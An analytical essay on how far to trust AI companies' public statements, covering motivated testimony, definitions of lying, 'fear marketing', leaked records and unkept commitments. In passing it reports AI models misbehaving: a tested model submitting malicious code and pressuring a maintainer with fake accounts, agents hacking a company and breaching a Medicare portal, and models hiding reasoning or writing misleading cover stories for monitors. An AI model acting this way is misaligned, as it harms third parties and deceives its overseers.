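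Other commenters gave reasons why researchers might say that AGI is far away. Some older researchers had good reason to sound cautious because they had lived through "AI winters", periods when funders withdrew after inflated promises had failed. Saying that AGI is far away but that narrower AI will transform business also lets a researcher feel important without thinking about the dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, had all said in public that AGI was distant. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinion, but denied that she could have written an equally good essay about it.

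Nobody in the exchange measured either bias. Taylor admitted that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for short timelines had merit, so her conclusion depended on a technical judgement that the essay didn't defend. One critic traced much of the disagreement to a single estimate, which facts about who funds whom can't settle. Taylor was 99% sure that training a human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many lifetimes as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, took games of Go. The critic put the probability at about 50%.

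Motive does affect how much weight testimony deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is close. Experts with nothing to gain would say it is close 80% of the time if it were, and 10% of the time if it weren't, so hearing one of them say so raises the reader's estimate to 67%. Experts who raise money by claiming AGI is close would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so hearing one of them raises the estimate only to 28%.

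The motive makes the claim much weaker evidence, but the reader still ends up above the initial 20%. The claim would lower the estimate only if experts made it more often when it was false than when it was true, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't imply that. Taylor's argument is a good reason for a reader at 67% to come down to 28%, but going down to 5% would take evidence about AI. On the same figures, if an expert could raise money by saying that AGI is close but declines to say so, the reader's estimate falls to 3%.

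Agreement among many speakers is weaker evidence than it seems if they share a motive. The 73% of executives in Taylor's survey mostly came from companies that would benefit from enthusiasm about AI, so they shouldn't count as hundreds of independent witnesses.

### Whether honest bias is lying

Alexander also objected to the word "scam". He expected Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then, when challenged, explained that he only meant she had some unconscious bias like everybody else. He thought her essay made the same shift in meaning. The quarrel that followed matters here because people who distrust an organisation's statements nearly always end up arguing about whether it lied.

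The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that a lie need not be false, because the usual definition depends on what the speaker believes and intends. A founder who privately expects AGI in fifty years but tells investors ten is lying, even if AGI does arrive in ten. If wishful thinking has convinced the founder that it will take ten years, the same statement is not a lie, even if AGI never arrives.

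In "Against Lie Inflation" (2019), Alexander defended this narrower use. If "lying" includes unconscious bias, nearly everyone is a liar, and listeners learn little from hearing someone called one. He expected that people would call their opponents liars and excuse the same failing in their friends as ordinary human weakness. He also expected that everyone would be angrier, and that people who might have listened to a suggestion that they were biased would defend themselves instead.

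Zack Davis replied in "Maybe Lying Doesn't Exist" (2019) that the point about anger is an appeal to consequences, because whether Elijah will be upset at being called a liar has no bearing on whether he is one. Davis also noted that the trick of switching between definitions lets a liar pass off a lie as bias, just as it lets an accuser make bias sound like fraud. His deeper objection was that if people who say convenient false things mostly avoid checking them, conscious intent to deceive may be missing from most of the cases we want to call lies. Davis quoted a 2014 essay in which Alexander himself called a politician's misreading of a real statistic a lie, apparently without knowing what the politician believed.

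Alexander replied that definitions are tools, and that consequences are a good reason to choose one over another. If programmers will keep forgetting semicolons, that is a reason not to design a language that crashes without them. He seems right, and most listeners do hear "liar" as an accusation of intentional deception. But Davis has the better point about blame. Self-serving reasoning responds to incentives, so excusing people whenever they fail to notice that their claims are false rewards them for not noticing.

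A commenter on Davis's essay offered a test for distinguishing lies, motivated reasoning and mistakes. Someone says "I'll be there in ten minutes" when it will take twenty, and a friend then asks privately, with nothing at stake, how long it will take. If the person immediately says twenty, the original statement was a lie. If they still say ten, but find on checking that they had conveniently forgotten the traffic, it was motivated reasoning. If they had estimated carefully and got it wrong, it was a mistake. The commenter thought Taylor was accusing people of motivated reasoning, and that most people with short timelines were at worst making an honest mistake.

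Gabriel Alfour's definition of lying doesn't require intent. In *On lies and liars*, he says that someone lies when they communicate "anti-information", including by omission or misdirection. Anti-information predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Alfour once worked with someone who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and was certain of meeting each one. He counts the last assurance as a lie, because anybody who thought about the first four would have been less sure.

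Under this definition, honest people can lie consistently. Alfour describes groups that have collected answers to newcomers' objections over many years and kept the ones that best defended the status quo. A newcomer raises a reasonable concern, finds the answer persuasive and repeats it to outsiders in good faith.

*A criterion for deception* uses information theory to reach a similar position, defining deception as "misinformation on expectation". That covers a person who gets out of an invitation by exaggerating the importance of a real but minor errand. The definition is hard to limit because, as Davis observes in a later essay, *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. Alfour partly avoids this problem by reserving "liar" for a predictable pattern.

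Someone deciding whether to rely on a company's announcements mainly needs to know whether listening will leave them more wrong, which is Alfour's question. "Misleading" describes such announcements well enough, but "lie" will still sound like a claim about what the speaker believed, however the accuser defines it.

### How the 2019 argument aged

Anyone who stopped expecting rapid progress because of Taylor's essay forecast badly. Taylor relied on Marcus's main complaint, that deep learning would have to be extended before it could reason. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's model Claude had found. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Marcus's defenders can argue that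 the models of 2026 contain the extensions he was asking for, but those extensions still arrived within eight years of his tweet. People with a financial stake in AI were closer to expecting that than their critics were.

In a 2019 comment on the essay, Sarah Constantin said she expected public opinion to swing from treating AI as a panacea to wanting to "burn it with fire", and legitimate research to lose its funding. Six years later, she wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, and that the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been directionally correct that people underrated AI. She still thought they made bad arguments, and that "AGI" may have been the wrong name for what was coming.

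None of this makes the boosters' testimony reliable in hindsight, because they would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. It is also too early to judge the executives who expected AGI within ten years of 2019, since that period ends in 2029. Taylor may also have been right about the incentives, as grants and investment do go to people who promise a lot. Her mistake was to treat a reason to ignore some people's claims as a reason to expect the opposite.

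### Warnings as advertisements

In the second dispute, the speakers appear at first to be speaking against their own interests. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Washington Times (2026), he added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

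Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

The most persuasive version of the charge allows that the speaker may be sincere. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it. Companies seeking such high valuations need investors to think they own the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could end humanity makes it sound that powerful. Buyers may also reason that a machine able to wipe out civilisation can probably handle routine office tasks such as email.

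According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), describing AI as dangerous also benefits AI companies by supporting the idea that only a few of them can build it safely. In July 2026 Anthropic put the message that AI is dangerous into a commercial, which Landymore (2026) covered in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

Other critics care more about which problems the warnings displace. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts official statements from different years. A 2016 US government paper and a 2021 European Commission paper listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society, but by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the industry's language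 about extinction. This is decent evidence that the warnings changed the agenda, but it doesn't show whether they were true, since a correct warning ought to change the agenda too.

Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, went much further. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, VandeHei (2026) reports Sharka's view that the technology has plateaued and that the laboratories train frightening behaviour into "autonomous" agents that they are faking. Sharka says they talk of doom to prop up their valuations before selling shares, and to bring about a delay in which they can build something that matches the hype. When asked, he said he was comfortable seeing the word "lying" in print. OpenAI and Anthropic answered that their fears come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen. Outsiders haven't seen these either, so they can't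 check that answer.

As VandeHei points out, Sharka sells a competing product. Many people who make this charge have a stake of their own. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling a warning from Anthropic "fear-based marketing". The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has called the idea that AI could wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous". Discounting the warnings because of their motive but taking these rebuttals at face value would repeat the error that Alexander found in Taylor's essay.

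### Checking the charge

Sharka's version is the easiest to test because he makes claims about the technology as well as about motives. The plateau he described did not exist. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after he spoke, and Axios was already describing large gains over the previous year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness in AI research.

Events in 2026 fit poorly with the idea that the laboratories stage their models' bad behaviour. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute (2026) reports no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and it had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, but the testers did not work for Anthropic. CNN (2026)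 reported that Meta, whose chief executive has long played down the risk of catastrophe, confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

OpenAI did not use its worst incident as advertising either. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. A company that wanted to publicise the danger of its products would hardly have waited three months.

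These events are good evidence that AI agents sometimes do serious things nobody asked for. They are much weaker evidence for Hubinger's 10%, which depends on forecasts about systems that don't exist yet.

These points don't refute Serazio's version, which allows that the danger is real. It leaves open whether people issue the warnings because of their sales value, and history counts somewhat against that explanation. Neither the philosopher Nick Bostrom nor Altman was promoting a share sale when he warned of the risk. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about it, in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

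Altman's word is hard to rely on, though, because he was about to start a company that attracted money and staff partly by promising to handle this threat. In 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his essay "The Intelligence Age" (2024) doesn't mention extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026, days before Coxon's resignation, he and other OpenAI leaders described AI as entering a frightening phase. He may have said whatever was useful at the time, or he may have changed his mind twice as the technology changed. We can't tell which from the timing, because share sales and alarming new models arrived in the same months.

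There may also be a selection effect. Investors could profit from the fear of AI without inventing it, by funding founders who believed AI would be enormously powerful. Such founders are more likely than most to believe that it could be catastrophic. They could be entirely sincere, and the fact that people with their views run the leading companies would still be weak evidence that the views are right.

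The companies with the most technology to sell have mostly played down the risk of extinction, which is not what we would expect if talking about it were simply a good way to sell technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

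This suggests that executives who don't believe in the danger rarely claim to, which makes the claim better evidence of belief than the marketing theory implies. But the comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft and Amazon have large existing businesses that regulators could hurt, whereas a young company that loses money depends on investors' expectations and may gain more by sounding alarming.

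The warnings also have downsides that an advertisement normally wouldn't. In the poll Axios cited in March, only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reported that after Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues for moving faster to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence outright.

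Farrell and Gibbons's model of two audiences describes this position fairly well. A warning that makes the product look impressive to investors also alarms voters and lawmakers, and because the warning is public, the company can't give each group a different version. Whether the company gains overall depends on how much a higher share price is worth compared with the risk of a ban. Outsiders don't know how the two compare, and the companies may not either.

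## What do private records and insiders show about public statements?

Lawsuits, leaks and freedom-of-information requests occasionally let outsiders compare what a company's staff wrote to one another with what the company was telling the public. These records are never complete, but they offer evidence of what the speaker believed at the time, which outsiders can't determine from motives alone.

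### Oil and tobacco

The best-measured case is the oil company ExxonMobil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 of its documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion columns) from The New York Times. They coded each document for whether it treated climate change as real, human-caused, serious and solvable. The types of document that were easier for the public to see expressed more doubt on all four points.

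They later learned of advertorials they had missed, so they searched newspaper archives and published new counts in 2020. These are the results on whether warming is real and human-caused:

| Type of document | Examined | Took a position | Share of those that accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed articles | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
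| Advertorials, 1989–2004 | 457 | 39 | 21% |

Of the 39 advertorials that took a position, 28 expressed doubt. Only 4 of the 20 internal papers date from the same years as those advertorials, so judging by the internal papers alone, the company might just have changed its mind. But the gap remains when Supran and Oreskes restrict the published documents to 1989–2004, and the evidence for warming was getting stronger over that period.

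ExxonMobil objected that the study obscured the fact that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999. If Exxon had done the research and Mobil had bought the advertisements, neither would have contradicted itself. But Supran and Oreskes found that both companies had done mainstream climate research and spread doubt before the merger, and that the merged company continued to spread doubt. In a 2000 advertorial, for instance, ExxonMobil complained that a US government climate assessment relied on "unreliable models".

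Supran and Oreskes coded the advertorials' positions themselves, and Oreskes was already a well-known critic of corporate campaigns against science. But they published supporting quotations for all the advertorials, so readers can check the coding.

The advertorials changed after 2004. From then on, 15 acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 did so only by implication, mostly by discussing ways to cut emissions. None stated outright that climate change is real and human-caused. A reader using Scott Alexander's method of asking which plain sentence the company kept avoiding could have noticed this without seeing any internal papers.

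In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf checked ExxonMobil's own forecasts against the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections its scientists reported from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. The average projection was about 0.2°C of warming per decade. The doubt in the advertisements therefore didn't come from the company's own modelling. ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and pointed to a New York judge who ruled in its favour in 2019. That case was about a different question, whether the company had misled investors over how it accounted for future climate costs.

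Tobacco companies left a much larger archive, because legal settlements in the 1990s obliged them to publish millions of internal documents. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 its chief executive and six others told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo alone can't prove what those executives believed 31 years later, but thousands of such documents are stronger evidence, and in 2006 a US federal judge relied on them in finding that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

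### Greg Brockman's diary

The fullest private record of an AI developer comes from a lawsuit between OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million while it was a non-profit and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its charitable mission and enriched themselves. The evidence included emails, diary entries and sometimes embarrassing text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

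Musk's fraud claim concerned assurances that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that in September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told him that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". On 6 November Brockman wrote in his private notes: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they were "doing b-corp" three months later, he went on, "then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.)

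Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted these lines in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, she thought they could suggest an intent to deceive but could also be read in other ways, some perhaps innocent.

OpenAI gave its own reading in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints longer extracts. At the time, Musk wanted Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to commit to the non-profit on terms that included more board seats for himself. OpenAI argues that Brockman was explaining why they couldn't honestly accept, and that they never did. The fuller text supports this, since the sentence about lying reads much more like a refusal to make a promise than a plan to break one.

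In another line, Brockman imagined turning OpenAI into a for-profit and wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". This line is harder for OpenAI to answer, because "correctly" means Brockman thought the accusation would be true. OpenAI replies that the preference for a for-profit was no secret and that Musk and his staff had heard about it.

The note can't show that what Zilis passed on in September was false when she wrote it, because Brockman may have changed his mind between September and the date of the note. But the judge also cited assurances that Altman and Brockman gave in late 2017 and early 2018. By OpenAI's own account, the founders had by then decided to try raising money as a non-profit for a while, and it was clear that they would eventually need another structure. Unless Musk already knew this, anyone who told him in those months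 that they were still enthusiastic about the non-profit was leaving out what he would most have wanted to know.

In his court filing, Musk said he had insisted that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic. In the notes of the call that the filing quoted, he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", with some kind of company in mind. He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

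The private record also confirms some of OpenAI's public statements. The founders did think they needed far more money than donors would give. On the same call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI. He had no investors or reporters to impress, so this is decent evidence that at least some of the founders really were worried about AI in 2017. It is much weaker evidence of what guides the company in 2026.

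The trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, so the verdict does not clear them. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury heard three weeks of evidence and took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), jurors found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

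### The board and the chief executive

beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* quotes The New Yorker on OpenAI's founding premise, that a non-profit board would have a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. That only works if the board knows what the company is doing. In April 2026 the magazine published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who used internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* summarises the memos they describe, in which Sutskever and other senior figures alleged a pattern of misleading statements and evasiveness, particularly about safety and governance.

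Sutskever was in a good position to know, but not all of what he wrote was first-hand. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, he said that much of his material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI has responded to the allegations by saying that a law firm reviewed the episode and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, which is a weaker finding than that he had told the board the truth.

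The staff's reasons for backing Altman are also disputed. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote privately to California's attorney general, who had the power to block the company's restructuring. They insisted there was "zero support" for the idea that employees had acted out of financial interest. The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained the letter and described it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. A former employee who had signed the petition for Altman told him that the lawyers' claim was "a blatant lie". Staff were about to sell shares, and some had millions of dollars at stake. The former employee said many didn't trust Altman but thought the company would die without him. Neither the former employee nor the lawyers can speak for everyone who signed.

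The letter also clarified OpenAI's announcement, ten days earlier, that the non-profit would stay in control after the restructuring. The lawyers confirmed that the non-profit could dismiss the new company's directors. But they conceded that those directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, whereas the existing agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The announcement was true in a weaker sense than most readers would have assumed. The finance chief of SoftBank, which had invested $30 billion, said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". OpenAI did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

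Elsewhere in the letter, the lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual governance, while Bloomberg had reported that the funding round was oversubscribed. Lovely sees a contradiction, but there probably isn't one, because a round can attract more money than it needs even if many investors stay away.

### Regulation in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023 Altman urged the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. A month later, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken their planned law, the AI Act.

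OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper in September 2022 about the EU's draft AI law. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of ChatGPT's forerunner, though it conceded that people could use the model for high-risk purposes. The label mattered because the draft law required transparency, traceability and human oversight of high-risk systems. eDiscovery Today (2023) notes that Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for the same thing, wanting the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to risky tasks rather than on those that build general-purpose models. Several of OpenAI's amendments appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, according to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation*.

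Taken literally, OpenAI's two positions are compatible. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems, and OpenAI could say that GPT-3 wasn't one. ChatGPT was also released in the eight months between the paper and his testimony, which could have changed minds at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views, and that both the draft and the technology had since changed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* adds that OpenAI encouraged legislators to create a separate category for "foundation models", whose makers would have lighter duties.

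The documents are much harder to reconcile with the impression that OpenAI was eager for strict rules on its own products. Altman had written when he proposed the laboratory in 2015 that it would aggressively support all regulation. A European Commission source quoted by International Business Times said that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like" at a meeting in 2022, and that officials thought it was worried about overregulation. Calling for regulation in general commits a company to about as little as agreeing that all Americans are entitled to health care. A law's effect on the company depends more on which products it covers, and OpenAI argued for narrower coverage.

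### What employees tell reporters

Documents tend to come out years late, whereas employees can describe what is happening now, though outsiders mostly have to take their word for it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety.

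Neither company's reply was really a denial. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when doing so put it at a disadvantage. It mentioned a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

These accounts fit the companies' public warnings fairly well, which counts against the theory that the warnings are only marketing. An anonymous employee who says that a model is too dangerous to sell is unlikely to be trying to promote it. The fear about profits, by contrast, is a forecast of what executives will do, and most of the people making it won't take part in those decisions.

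In the next day's Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson denied the report, saying that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

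Amodei replied himself that afternoon. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes handing governance to AI but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals who talk about human agency of repeating slogans without changing their products.

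Amodei's denial covers less than it seems to. He was speaking for himself, so he could be entirely truthful even if some of his staff held the view that Axios described. He also rejected the most extreme wording of the charge but did not deny milder versions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

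Most of those remarks fit his distinction between governing and doing tasks. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and he has also said there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because it suggests a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values. He offered the idea as one possibility among several, so it is weak evidence that he wants it, but it does give readers reason to ask what exactly he was denying.

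Both sides had something to gain that day. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and its shares had just fallen below their first-day price. Dean Ball, who told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, is a strategist at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

### Why access can mislead

People with contacts inside a powerful institution know things that others don't, but even honest ones tend to overstate how far the institution agrees with them.

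Suppose that 10% of a company's staff want it to stop training new models. A campaigner knows ten people there, all from safety conferences, and six of them want to stop. Two of the other four say they sympathise, because they like the campaigner and would rather have an ally than a critic. Having heard support from eight of the ten, the campaigner tells everyone that the company privately agrees.

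The campaigner also has reasons to believe that people inside the company secretly agree. It is easier to raise money for a plan to influence a company that seems open to persuasion, and executives are more likely to listen to someone who speaks well of them. Someone who says that an institution disagrees with them may also have a motive, perhaps to rally its opponents. But that motive is usually weaker, so claims of secret agreement deserve more doubt. Even an accurate count of the insiders who agree may not predict much, because a few people make the decisions.

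In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) quoted another insider, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is true, the people with the most power over the models are also the most worried about them. An anonymous staff survey could test this and would be better evidence than conversations with reporters.

Axios quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear in private.

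Employees have ordinary reasons to be careful about what they say in public. Many hold shares in the company. Large companies often decide who may give interviews, and their press offices may ask to edit a podcast before it goes out. A researcher who produces one alarming headline may not get permission again. So people choose dull words, such as "self-exfiltration" for an AI escaping from its data centre. Some safety researchers also worry that if they embarrass the company, executives will dismiss them as troublemakers and stop listening to them about more important matters.

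People inside the field disagree about whether company researchers should sound calmer in public than they are in private. Some call it normal professional discretion, and a reasonable concession in return for influence over how the company builds its models. Others answer that when the people who are supposed to be worried talk calmly about technical matters, the public concludes that they have the situation under control. The second group seems right about the effect on listeners, whether or not the discretion is justified. Mild words from a company researcher on a podcast are poor evidence of mild beliefs. They are also poor evidence that the chief executive wants to hide anything, since a press office will discourage alarming quotes out of habit.

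Alarming statements are stronger evidence when they come from a named current employee, because that person has something to lose. But how much employees stand to lose varies between companies. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction under his own name, and two months later Axios still described him as the head of alignment at Anthropic. Better legal protection for whistleblowers would further reduce what employees stand to lose by speaking.

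### Who picked the documents

Most of these private records became public because someone wanted to use them to win an argument. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman in fragments and once stopped just before the words "just without him", which suggest that Musk already knew about the wish for a for-profit. OpenAI published longer passages, but it also chose where to start and stop, and it left out text, with the omission marked, in the middle of the most contested entry.

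Selection affects the ExxonMobil study as well. The company supplied 22 of the 32 internal papers after journalists accused it of hiding what it knew. It had a reason to pick papers that made its scientists look honest, so the true share of internal papers in which they accepted human-caused warming could be lower than 80%. This is less of a concern for the peer-reviewed articles because they were already public.

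People also write differently for different readers. While OpenAI's lawyers were telling the attorney general that its critics' arguments echoed those of its competitors, its staff were emailing some of the same critics to propose a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". It can be hard to tell what someone believes even from their diary. In a single day's notes, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out" and that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". He seems to have been arguing with himself during a negotiation, and either line could be quoted as evidence of his aims.

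The same notes show that one founder's view is weak evidence of OpenAI's. Brockman recorded that Sutskever's preferences were "not set in stone" and that Altman mostly wanted the two of them to be happy. The founders look a lot like Cyert and March's coalition, still bargaining over the organisation's purpose. The for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019 is better evidence of the outcome than anything Brockman wrote in 2017. Anthropic's "god in a box" slide is even weaker evidence than Brockman's notes, because it is several years old and a phrase on a product slide could be a joke, a pitch or a plan.

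Future records may reveal less, because executives who saw lawyers use Brockman's diary in a lawsuit will probably write less down. If the next lawsuit uncovers nothing damaging, that will be weaker evidence of honesty than it would have been in 2017.

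## Have AI developers kept their public promises?

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise without knowing what its leaders privately intended. If it said it would publish test results, for example, they can check whether it did. With AI developers, outsiders often can't complete this check, because many of the promises are vague and the companies hold most of the evidence about whether they kept them.

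### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to look for dangers in their own models by attacking them ("red-teaming"), to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it.

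The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its model weights. Two of the researchers independently answered each question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

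The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, just ahead of Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The averages for single commitments varied just as widely:

| Commitment | Average | What to know when reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | The only commitment that required publication |
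| Research on societal risks | 55% | Includes vague duties such as "protecting children" |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 got a point for joining one government consortium |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
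| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The average score for model weights depends on how one company is scored. Wang and colleagues' summary gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Their detailed table gives full marks to one of those 11, the data-analysis company Palantir, which would raise the average to 23%.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence good enough to earn the point. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without publishing evidence of it. Its promise to secure its weights did not include describing how, and publishing the details could help someone steal them.

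The strength of a zero as evidence therefore depends on how likely a company that had done the work would be to mention it. If half of all companies have an insider-threat programme and 60% of those keep quiet about it, then out of 200 companies, 60 have an unannounced programme and 100 have none. Finding no announcement would lower the probability that a company has a programme from 50% to 38%. Companies have more reason to announce rewards for reporting flaws, because a secret reward attracts no reports. If 95% of companies that offer a reward advertise it, finding no advertisement lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%. The eight zeros on outside reporting are therefore a much more serious finding than the zeros on security, which got more attention.

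The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues credited a company for any constructive step, even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies also do this to sell their models, so that point isn't evidence that the promise changed anything.

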